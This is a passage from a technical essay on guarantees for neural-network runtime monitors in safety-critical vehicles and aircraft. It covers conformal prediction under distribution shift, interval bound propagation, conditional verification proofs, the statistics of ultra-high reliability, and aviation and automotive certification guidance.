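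*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts the conformal method to a known shift. It weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of such inputs in operation divided by their frequency in the calibration data. In the winter example, the weight is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for a day image and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a night image.

For example, a calibration set might contain 950 day images and 50 night images. Six of the day images and four of the night images score at least as high as a new night image. Without weights, the new image's p-value is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. With weights of 0.53 for each day image and 10 for each night image, those ten images and the new one count for 6 × 0.53 + 4 × 10 + 10 = 53.2 out of a total of 1,010, so the p-value is 5.3%. A monitor with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5% would warn without the weights but not with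 them, because the image is unusual in a mostly daytime set but fairly ordinary for a night image.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes the actual coverage more variable (*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, 2024). The usual rule of thumb estimates this size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 images above, this gives about 190.

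Guarantees for one particular calibration set can weaken even more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Well under 1% of the calibration data can lie in that region, yet a bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the whole calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

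The method depends on three assumptions:

- The engineers know the likelihood ratio, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption. In practice they usually have to estimate it from unlabeled operational data, which adds an error of its own.
- Every kind of input in operation could also have occurred in the calibration data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) includes in its statement of the theorem. Snow violates it, because no weighting of day and night images produces a snowy one.
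- The relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. A country where a familiar sign has a different meaning would violate this. The condition matters for claims about errors, but not for the alarm rate, which depends only on the inputs.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Engineers who do not know the shift can state the largest shift under which the guarantee should hold. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow both small changes to all inputs and arbitrary changes to a small share of them. They then work out how these changes affect the scores, which are single numbers and much easier to handle than images.

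In the 2018 digit monitor, for example, the score is the Hamming distance to the closest recorded pattern, so flipping one neuron raises it by at most one, provided the predicted digit stays the same. Suppose conditions in operation flip at most one neuron per image, except in 0.3% of images, which may change in any way. With γ = 3, the monitor warns at a distance of four or more. An image can reach that distance only if its original distance was at least three, which was true of 0.6% of the validation images, or if it is among the exceptional 0.3%. The alarm rate is therefore at most 0.9%, apart from sampling error. With γ = 2, the bound is 2.3% by the same reasoning.

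With the larger γ, the monitor misses more errors. If snow could make up 1% of images and change their scores arbitrarily, no threshold could guarantee an alarm rate below 1% without switching the monitor off.

Engineers cannot determine from calibration data alone how large a shift to allow. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabeled data from the new conditions to bound the loss of coverage. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, train the model to reduce the effect of the shift. On six data sets, they reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. This gain is useful for prediction, but an error of that size in a monitor could mean an actual alarm rate above 4% when the target is 1%.

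### Reshaping the test set

Once a car is on the road, engineers can soon notice a higher alarm rate by counting warnings, but they can't see a higher error rate without labeled images. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a way to estimate the error rate without collecting or labeling operational images. The car records how often the network's neurons take different values, and engineers discard images from the original labeled test set until the rest produce those values about as often. They then recalculate the error rate on the remaining images.

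The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the range of values that each monitored neuron could possibly take, by passing the full range of inputs through the network layer by layer. In the paper's small example, inputs between −1 and 1 give one neuron a range of 0 to 14 and another a range of 0 to 5.
2. Divide the range into bins of equal width. With a width of 3, five bins cover both neurons.
3. In operation, count how often each neuron's value falls into each bin. The car needs to keep only these counts.
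4. Do the same for the test set. The two sets are similar if, for every neuron and every bin, the shares differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.
5. Find the smallest group of test images whose removal makes the two sets similar.

The last step is easy with a single neuron, but with several, removing an image to improve the match for one neuron may worsen it for another. The researchers therefore give each image a variable that is 1 if the image is removed and 0 if it is kept, and write the similarity conditions as linear inequalities. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs then finds the smallest set of images to remove.

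In the winter example, suppose a neuron's value is always low by day and high at night. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver keeps all 500 night images and 520 of the day images. These contain about 34 missed errors, or 3.3%, close to the true winter rate of 3.4%. The estimate is less precise than the original because it uses only about a tenth of the test set.

The method only removes images, so it cannot add a condition that the test images lack. If snow pushed a neuron into a bin that no test image reaches, and did so often enough to exceed the tolerance, the solver would find no solution, which would at least reveal the gap.

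Other shifts can escape notice because the method compares neurons one at a time. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of the images, always together in the test set but never together in operation. The share of images that turn each neuron on is exactly the same in both settings, although the images are quite different. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou state that the method assumes the monitored neurons adequately reflect the distribution of the inputs.

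Their small trial used 20 neurons from a digit-recognition network, a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines, and an "operational" set of 5,300 images with far fewer of them. The solver usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop when up to 20,000 images could be removed. In most runs, reshaping the test set brought its mix of digits closer to that of the operational set, although the method used no operational labels. This is encouraging, but they did not compare the estimated error rate with the true one.

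### Measuring a monitor on the road

Engineers could avoid the mismatch by testing under the actual conditions of use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply this approach to a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. They restrict each assessment to a narrow slice of operation, such as dry urban intersections by day, at 10 to 15 meters per second, with one software version, and a different speed band counts as a different slice. Even within a slice, they describe the assumption that decisions are independent and identically distributed as "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions influence one another.

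It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor's output was correct. If it makes a car brake and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and their conclusion depends on the simulation.

Incomplete records are another problem. If a log counts failures but does not separate false alarms from missed alarms, an assessor might try to compensate with cautious assumptions. Salako and Muhammad show that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

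An illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions in one slice, with two false alarms and two missed alarms. If the decisions were independent, the missed-alarm rate would be at most about 0.013% with 95% confidence. That would be good enough for many purposes, but it is far from what the most critical systems require.

### Failures too rare to count

At 95% confidence, the earlier formula for a test without failures, ln(1/δ)/ε, gives about 3/ε independent trials. A limit of one failure in a thousand hours therefore requires about 3,000 hours without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion hours requires about 3 billion. Driving day and night, one car would take about 340,000 years to complete 3 billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would take about 340 years.

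For airliners, a target failure rate of one in a billion is less excessive than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% probability of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Image tests fall far short of this level. A perfect result on all 10,000 validation digits would support an upper bound of three errors per 10,000 images. At ten images a second, that bound allows about 11 errors an hour. The two rates differ by a factor of about ten billion, though the comparison is crude because one misread image seldom causes an accident and neighboring video frames are not independent.

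Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 and examined two ways around it. The first is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. By that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

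The second is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only when two fail together, independence implies about three system failures in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, that estimate is too low by a factor of more than 300, yet a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% probability of showing none. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which joint failures among 27 versions of a program were far more common than independence predicted.

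Littlewood and Strigini explain that different versions of a program can fail together partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. The same concern applies to a network and its activation monitor. If a scooter produces an activation pattern typical of a car, the network can misclassify it while the monitor raises no alarm.

### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much confidence failure-free operation justifies when there is no earlier evidence. After t hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the system will run for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours, the probability of another 9,000 without a failure is only 10%. Stronger claims need prior evidence, for example from verification or similar systems.

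Bayesian statistics combines such evidence with test results, but it usually requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they can rarely justify those numbers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present a method that requires much less. Engineers state how confident they are, before testing, that the system meets a strict design goal, and the method assumes the least favorable distribution over failure rates that fits this statement.

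Let g be the goal, θ the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most g, and p the less strict limit that the engineers want to claim. After n hours without a failure, their confidence in p is at least

θe^(−ng) / (θe^(−ng) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

For a goal of one failure in ten billion hours and a claim of one in a billion, the formula gives these test times:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
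|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | none |

The 95% here is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. In the 3/ε rule, it means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have passed the test at most 5% of the time.

A strong prior makes a large difference only because it already assumes most of the conclusion. A million failure-free hours would barely change any row of the table. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They accept that some targets will remain impractical to test, but find that the method can support useful claims for less extreme ones.

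Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The limit is then how far the simulator can be trusted. For a neural network that processes camera images, the original problem returns, because simulated images may differ from real ones.

They also argue that probabilities are useful even though they are so hard to establish. If a probabilistic argument shows that there are few grounds for confidence in a system, they call this "a benefit, not a defect". Certifying the system by another method does not remove the uncertainty, because someone still has to judge how often systems that pass will have accidents.

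### Why shift leaves the sure guarantee intact

This reply applies directly to the 2018 argument. Distribution shift does not affect the sure guarantee, as long as the deployed network computes as it did when the engineers built the stored set of patterns. If snow changes every pattern, each warning still correctly indicates that the pattern is absent from the set. The guarantee holds because it includes no claim about future inputs, so a sound monitor could warn about every snowy image or none.

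Cheng and colleagues relied on the kind of claim they had called hard to certify when they chose γ and interpreted the warnings. At γ = 2, for example, about 32% of the digit monitor's warnings were for misclassified digits, but a shift can change this share. Suppose a worn camera caused 2% of correctly classified digits to trigger warnings, instead of 0.4%, and changed nothing else. Fewer than 9% of the warnings would then be for misclassified digits, although every warning would still be genuine.

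Engineers can use the two guarantees together to look for drift. Suppose the digit monitor with γ = 2 warned about 120 of the next 10,000 images, after 60 in validation. Because the monitor is sound, all 120 patterns are new to the record. That conditions have changed is a statistical inference, and a strong one here if the images are independent, because chance would hardly ever produce such a large increase. The monitor would miss a shift that kept the patterns inside the stored set, even if the network made more errors.

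## Can the sure guarantee reach beyond the recorded inputs?

A sound monitor's guarantee covers only the recorded inputs, but researchers have extended it without assuming anything about the data distribution. Cheng's 2020 monitor never warns about an input that is close enough to a recorded one. An earlier study of a steering network from Audi uses the recorded inputs as the assumption of a safety proof, so the absence of a warning also carries a guarantee. Both approaches give sure guarantees about inputs that nobody has collected, but how many future inputs they cover is still an empirical question.

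### Tolerating small disturbances

When Cheng ran activation monitors on a laboratory race track, they gave too many false alarms. He attributed this partly to tiny changes, such as changes in light during the day, and found that enlarging the record with validation images was not enough. Hamming enlargement tolerates a fixed number of flipped neurons, but nothing ensures that a slight change in light flips only that many.

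Cheng's construction instead starts with a disturbance of size Δ at a layer k_p before the monitored layer, where engineers choose both Δ and k_p. For each training image, the algorithm calculates lower and upper bounds for every monitored neuron. These bounds must hold whenever no value at layer k_p shifts by more than Δ. If k_p = 0, the disturbance affects the pixels.

The algorithm then stores the bounds in place of the single recorded value:

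- If both bounds are above the threshold, it stores a 1.
- If both are at or below the threshold, it stores a 0.
- If they straddle the threshold, it stores "either", and the monitor accepts both values.

A box monitor enlarges its box to contain the bounds. This adds work only during construction. In operation, the monitor looks up the new pattern as before.

### Interval bound propagation

Cheng calculated the bounds with interval bound propagation, which replaces each neuron's value with a range. To find a neuron's smallest possible sum, the algorithm multiplies positive weights by the lower ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the upper ends. For the largest sum, it does the reverse. ReLU then turns any negative bound into zero, and the resulting ranges feed the next layer.

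Neurons B and C from the earlier three-neuron layer receive the values (1, 2). B computes x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.3, and C computes −0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂. With Δ = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 1.9 and 2.1. The smallest sum for C is −0.5 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 0.59, and the largest is −0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 0.81. Larger disturbances widen the ranges:

| Δ | Bounds for B | Bounds for C | Stored for B and C |
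|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1, 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 to 1.64 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 1, 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 to 2.48 | −0.07 to 1.47 | 1, either |
| 1.2 | −0.18 to 3.18 | −0.62 to 2.02 | either, either |

For a single layer, each neuron's range is exact. The bounds become loose at the next layer because the method treats these ranges as independent. With Δ = 0.1, B reaches its minimum only if x₁ = 0.9 and C only if x₁ = 1.1, but the next layer's bounds allow for both minimums at once.

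*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example in which bounding each neuron separately doubles the upper bound. Two inputs range from −1 to 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), another computes ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), and each can reach 3. A neuron in the next layer adds twice the first to twice the second and subtracts a third neuron that can be zero, so its upper bound is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. But the first neuron reaches 3 only at (1, −1), where the second is zero. Raising the inputs' upper limit to 1.1 gives a bound of 12.4, while an exact solver finds a true maximum of 6.2.

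The excess can grow with each layer. If every neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, ranges can widen tenfold at each layer, so a disturbance of 0.001 can grow to 1 after three layers. Other methods, such as zonotopes and star sets, track some relations between neurons and give tighter bounds but require more computation. Cheng's construction works with any of them.

### Lemma 1 and its proof

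Cheng's Lemma 1 states that if the monitor warns about an input, no training input lies within Δ of it at layer k_p. "Within Δ" means that every value at that layer differs by at most Δ. He states the lemma without a written proof, but one follows from the construction:

1. Suppose that some training image t does lie within Δ of the new image x. The values of x at layer k_p are then those of t, each shifted by at most Δ.
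2. The bounds for t hold for all such shifts, so for each monitored neuron the value v that x produces satisfies l ≤ v ≤ u, where l and u are the bounds.
3. If the algorithm stored a 1 for this neuron, l is above the threshold, so v is too. If it stored a 0, u is at or below the threshold, and so is v. If it stored "either", any v matches.
4. The pattern of x therefore matches the stored entry for t in every position, and the monitor does not warn. In the box version, the box contains the whole range from l to u, so it also contains v.
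5. A warning therefore means that no such t exists.

Neither this argument nor the basic containment proof uses probability. The basic proof is the special case where x and t are the same image, whereas Lemma 1 also covers infinitely many unrecorded inputs.

Cheng's version keeps a single record for all training images. If engineers keep one record per class, as in the 2018 work, the lemma covers only recorded images of the predicted class. If a disturbance changes the predicted class, the monitor searches a different record, which may not contain t.

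The converse is again false. An image can pass without a warning even if no training image lies within Δ of it, and loose bounds are one more reason this can happen.

### How much the lemma covers

At the pixel level, probably very few ordinary inputs lie within Δ of a training image, though the lemma does not determine how many. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the lemma no longer applies if even one of them differs by more than Δ. A slight, uniform change in brightness can stay within this limit, but shifting a car two pixels to the left usually exceeds it because pixels along the car's outline change from bright to dark.

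New images are more likely to be close to recorded ones when compared at a later layer, but closeness there is harder to interpret. An engineer can easily explain to an assessor that no pixel changed by more than 2%, whereas a shift of 0.1 in the seventeenth neuron has no such plain meaning.

Engineers can measure the coverage on held-out images. If 97% of them are within Δ of a training image at the chosen layer, at most 3% can trigger a warning. An image that close is guaranteed not to trigger one, but the 97% is an estimate that applies to future inputs only under the usual statistical assumptions.

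A larger Δ covers more inputs but weakens detection. Each "either" doubles the number of patterns that an image adds to the record. Ten of them give 1,024 patterns, twenty give about a million, and if all 40 neurons are "either" for even one image, the monitor never warns. A decision diagram can skip the test for an "either" neuron, so a nearly useless record may be very small, and memory use does not reveal the problem.

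Loose bounds have the same effect as a larger Δ. In verification, a bound that is too loose is usually easy to notice because the proof fails. In a monitor, Lemma 1 holds however loose the bounds are, and the only symptom is that the monitor gives fewer warnings.

The method at least enlarges the record more selectively than Hamming distance does. It lets only the neurons that the disturbance might flip take either value, whereas a Hamming distance of γ = 2 also accepts patterns in which two strongly active neurons have switched off.

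Cheng also describes a finer monitor that uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls in. The tolerant version stores every interval that the bounds touch. Hamming enlargement works poorly with this encoding because the distance loses its physical meaning, as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial. The codes 01 and 10 represent neighboring intervals but differ in two bits. The codes 00 and 10 differ in only one bit, even though another interval lies between them. Bounds on the neuron values avoid this problem.

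### The race-track trial

Cheng tested the monitor on a network that turns camera images into waypoints for a vehicle to follow. The best ordinary monitor gave in-domain false alarms on 0.62% of images, and adding tolerance for disturbances cut the rate to 0.125%. At ten frames a second, which the 2023 tutorial describes as realistic for automated driving, the rate falls from about 3.7 false alarms a minute to 0.75. One false alarm every 80 seconds may be acceptable if the vehicle only logs the image for later review, but not if each alarm makes it brake.

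Cheng created scenes with darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. The ordinary monitor warned about these scenes at a "substantially higher rate" than about normal ones, and he reports that the tolerant monitor detected them about as well.

He gives no detection rates, number of images or value for Δ. The false-alarm rates are consistent with a drop from five alarms to one in 800 images, but also with larger tests. If the test used 800 independent images, a single alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is higher than the reported rate before the change.

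The fall in false alarms is also the less surprising result, because tolerance, like any enlargement, can only remove warnings from a given monitor. The important claim is that detection held up, but there are no figures to support it.

Some of Cheng's other monitors raised no false alarms but also gave few warnings. He does not explain why. Loose bounds could cause this, and so could a layer whose neurons hardly respond to darkness or ice. He proposes studying how to train networks that are easier to monitor.

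### Turning the record into the assumption of a proof

Even with a tolerant monitor, the absence of a warning guarantees nothing about the network's output. A year earlier, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had found a use for the absence of a warning while trying to verify a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs a suggested next waypoint and orientation for the car, as a backup to the conventional perception system. They wanted to prove that it never outputs a suggestion to steer far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

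A direct proof is out of reach. Nobody can express "the road bends strongly to the right" as a formula over pixels, and the network is too large for existing solvers. The researchers therefore taught a second network to recognize right bends and analyzed only the last layers of the first:

1. They choose a layer near the output.
2. They record each neuron's range over the training images, as for a box monitor.
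3. They train a small network, the input property characterizer, to read the same layer and answer whether the road bends strongly to the right.
4. They describe the dangerous output, steering far left, with linear inequalities.
5. They ask a solver whether any combination of values within the ranges makes the characterizer answer yes while the remaining layers produce the dangerous output. These layers are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can settle the question exactly.
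6. If no such combination exists, they install a monitor that warns whenever a value leaves its range.

Suppose the car then meets a right bend that the characterizer would recognize, and the monitor raises no alarm. The values at the chosen layer are within the ranges, and the solver has already shown that no such combination of values produces a dangerous output. The network therefore cannot output a command to steer far left, even if the image is unlike any in the training data.

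The proof would be stronger if it did not depend on the monitor. Cheng and colleagues show that if the solver finds no dangerous combination among all conceivable values of the layer, the property holds for every image. The same is true if the solver searches only within bounds calculated from the full range of pixel brightness, because no image can produce values outside them. But that range includes noise and pictures without texture. The solver always returned counterexamples of this kind, and experts rejected them as unlike anything a car would encounter. Starting from the recorded values excludes many of these images, but the proof then depends on the monitor.

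The car could also run the characterizer while driving and warn when it reports a right bend but the network suggests far left. That would be a reasonable safeguard, but it would reveal the contradiction only when it happened. The proof establishes before release that this contradiction can't occur while the monitor raises no alarm.

### What the solver could prove

Using data recorded on a section of the German A9 highway in different weather and lanes, the researchers proved the far-left property under the monitored assumption. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right. They suspected a limitation of the network, but the failed proof does not establish this, because the ranges contain combinations of values that no road image produces, and a violation at any one of them makes the proof fail.

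Individual ranges were often too coarse, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighboring neurons. For example, suppose the training images give two neurons the values (1, 1.2), (3, 3.1) and (5, 5.3), and the network steers far left if the second value exceeds the first by more than 2. The ranges 1 to 5 and 1.2 to 5.3 allow the pair (1, 5.3), so the proof fails. The recorded differences, however, are all between 0.1 and 0.3. If the monitor also checks that the difference stays in this range, the solver can exclude all other pairs, and the proof succeeds.

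A stricter monitor thus makes the proof easier but raises more warnings. A larger Δ lets the monitor tolerate larger disturbances but makes the proof harder, because the ranges widen and the solver has more combinations to exclude. Engineers who want both tolerance and a proof have to find a Δ large enough to prevent false alarms and small enough for the proof to succeed.

### Where probability comes back in

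The proof covers only right bends that the characterizer recognizes. If the characterizer misses one, neither the proof nor the monitor gives any protection, because the solver never checked that case. Reporting a bend on a straight road does not invalidate the proof, but it makes the solver rule out more combinations than necessary.

Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that the characterizer overlooks a bend (unrelated to the Hamming distance γ). They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe for every bend in the training data that the characterizer overlooks.

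The probability 1 − γ can make the guarantee look stronger than it is, because γ counts overlooked bends as a share of all images. If 1% of images show a strong right bend and the characterizer overlooks half of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%, even though the proof doesn't cover half of the strong right bends. The share of bends that the characterizer overlooks, here 50%, is more informative. Both figures are estimated from labeled images, so they depend on how well those images represent conditions on the road. If snow hides the lane markings, for example, the characterizer may overlook more bends while every value the monitor checks stays within its range.

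For some conditions, the researchers could not train a useful characterizer. The one for detecting traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to layers near the output discarding information the network does not need for choosing a waypoint. The layers that are easiest to verify may therefore lack the information needed to state the property.

The same dependence appears in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a wider research agenda that proposes turning verified properties into runtime monitors. It notes that such a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the events the monitor observes. In the Audi network, "the road bends right" is such an event, and a learned component does the translation.

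### Extending the proof after an alarm

An alarm from this monitor means that the proof does not cover the image, though the output may still be safe. Engineers can widen the ranges to include the image, but they then need a new proof, and verifying a large network from scratch can take a long time.

Cheng and Yan found that much of the old proof can often be reused. A proof by bounds gives each layer a range of values and shows that values in each range produce only values in the next, and that the last range contains only safe outputs. If the widened ranges at the start still produce only values within the old ranges two layers later, the rest of the proof remains valid. In their small example, interval analysis cannot confirm this because it gives a bound of 12.4, above the old upper bound of 12. Computing the exact maximum, 6.2, does confirm it.

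They tried this on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that steered by camera around a race track. They recorded the range of each neuron over the whole data set, added a buffer, let the vehicle drive, and widened the ranges whenever an image exceeded them. For four networks, proving the property again took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. When they also retrained the network slightly, the new proof took between 4% and 38%. The property held every time. They analyzed only the layers after the convolutional ones, because verification tools could not handle the whole network.

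Each extension preserves the property that the solver checks, but makes the monitor accept more inputs. If the image that caused the alarm came from outside the design domain, the monitor may now miss similar images. Someone still has to decide whether the image belongs to that domain, because the solver can't determine this.

### Checking the bounds themselves

Both Lemma 1 and the conditional proof depend on calculations that can contain mistakes. Rerunning the recorded images is enough to test the basic guarantee, but not Lemma 1, which covers infinitely many inputs. A programming error that made one upper bound slightly too low could go unnoticed until a disturbed image produced a value above it.

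*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks the rules for computing bounds. A developer writes down the rule for each operation, such as ReLU or a weighted sum. The tool represents an arbitrary network symbolically and uses a solver to check whether any network and any values could break the bounds. For interval bound propagation, it verified the rules for five more activation functions in less than 0.7 seconds each. When the researchers inserted random errors into these rules, the tool found them in less than 0.3 seconds.

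For weighted sums, the result holds up to a chosen layer width; the researchers tested widths of up to 8,192 neurons. They left out smooth functions such as the sigmoid, for which the question may be undecidable. The tool checks the mathematical rule but not the software that applies it, so the software can still be faulty even when the rule is correct.

Another approach is to check each result instead of the method. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, want verifiers to output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Such proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the paper proposes merging neurons with similar ranges into a smaller network. One part of the proof then shows that the smaller network is safe, and the other shows that its possible outputs include every output of the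 original. The work is still in progress and has not yet been evaluated.

The proof must also apply to the network that actually runs. Engineers often convert a network into another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change its behavior, for example how it handles the edges of an image. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Execution, interval bounds and certificates then all refer to the same definition. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so engineers have to trust them.

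Rounding is a particular problem for interval bounds. Software can compensate by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this covers only the order of operations that the software itself uses. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always enclose the exact result but may not enclose the result of a deployed network that performs the operations in a different order. As with a min–max box, the remedy is a margin larger than the drift.

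### Verifying a certificate during operation

The methods so far finish their proofs before the system starts. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) leaves part of the proof until the system is running. Its method applies to controllers with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones, and the controller must never let it fall below zero. If these conditions hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state.

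Developers often train the barrier function as a neural network, so it may be wrong. Checking it everywhere becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, but the system will visit only a tiny part of the space. The monitor therefore checks the region that the system could reach soon:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the known limits on the controls.
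3. If this region touches an unsafe state, it finds the nearby boundary where the barrier function is zero and verifies the conditions there.
4. If the conditions fail, it warns, and a backup controller can take over.

Among states that produce the same activation pattern, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the conditions reduce to linear inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The monitor then moves on to patterns that differ in one neuron.

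Henzinger and colleagues also call their monitor sound, but they mean that if it does not warn, the certificate holds for the system's path up to the chosen horizon. A warning may be false, because the calculated region can contain states that the system would never reach. With an activation monitor, by contrast, only the warnings are certain.

The theorem requires that the calculated region contain the system's true path, that the check within the region be correct, and that the check finish before the next observation. The monitor must also look two observation intervals past the horizon, because the system keeps moving while the check runs. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 4 seconds, it must look 4.2 seconds ahead.

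The researchers tested the method in simulations of one satellite approaching another in orbit, using 323 random starting states. The controller acted every 100 milliseconds, and checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. For one barrier function, a conventional verifier had reached no answer after two hours, but the monitor found violations during operation. For another, which the verifier had already shown to be faulty, the monitor reported violations in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking only a few seconds ahead therefore misses most of the faults, although many of them may never matter if the system stays away from the affected region.

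The method needs a model that bounds where the system can go next. The equations of orbital motion provide one for a satellite, but no comparable equations bound what a car's camera will record a second from now. Even with a good model, if the system is already close to leaving the region that the barrier function protects when the warning comes, the backup controller may not have time to keep it inside.

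## What do safety standards ask for, and which guarantee answers them?

Safety approval starts with hazards, the ways a system could contribute to harm. Engineers rate each hazard, mainly by how severe the harm would be, and the rating determines how strict the requirements are for every function that could cause or prevent the hazard. Developers then gather evidence that each function meets its requirements, and an authority or an independent assessor decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

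One hazard of an automated landing system is that the aircraft descends toward a point beside the runway. Engineers might therefore require the system to detect a wrong runway position early enough to abandon the landing. The sure guarantee of an activation monitor makes approval easier only to the extent that it supports such requirements.

### Failure rates for hardware, evidence of process for software

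In aviation, the target of one failure in a billion hours applies to an aircraft's most dangerous failure conditions, whichever parts contribute to them. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a memory chip losing a bit. At the strictest level, these failures may violate a safety goal no more than about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates by observing thousands of identical parts until some break.

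Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. No feasible test could confirm a failure rate as low as the target. DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, therefore sets no failure rate for programs and instead requires more evidence for the most critical ones. Developers trace every requirement to code and tests, show that the tests exercise the structure of the code, and have other people check much of the work.

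This approach suits a monitor that looks up patterns in a stored set, but not the network. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) concludes that a requirements-driven framework is unsuitable for systems whose behavior comes from data. Nobody can write a requirement specifying which combinations of pixels form a runway, so an assessor cannot trace the network's weights to one.

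### What aviation guidance asks of a monitor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a counterpart for learned systems called learning assurance, which covers the data, the training process and the verification of the trained model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists these documents among its recent work:

- Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, gives guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.
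- NPA 2025-07, a proposed amendment from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA drafted it in response to the European Union's AI Act.
- Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, extends the guidance to more techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA opened it to ten weeks of comments.

None of the three was a finished rule at that point. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to extend the framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a development standard for aviation products that contain machine learning.

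EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage declining performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behavior after deployment, but its paper does not prescribe a particular detector. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarizes the certification guidance as a duty to supervise environmental conditions during operation and a duty to check whether operating conditions match the training distribution. An activation monitor can contribute to the second, but it does not measure visibility or the aircraft's position.

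*CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, covers the detection of foreign inputs in its chapter on safety assessment. The report therefore treats the detector as a way to control risk, so the detector's value depends on how much risk it removes.

EASA's individual objectives are more specific. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), list 19 of them from the agency's first guidance, published in 2021. Four matter most for an activation monitor:

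- *DM-03* asks applicants to record the input space and the operating parameters that determine which data they select. A set of activation patterns does not describe either, since it contains neither weather nor altitude.
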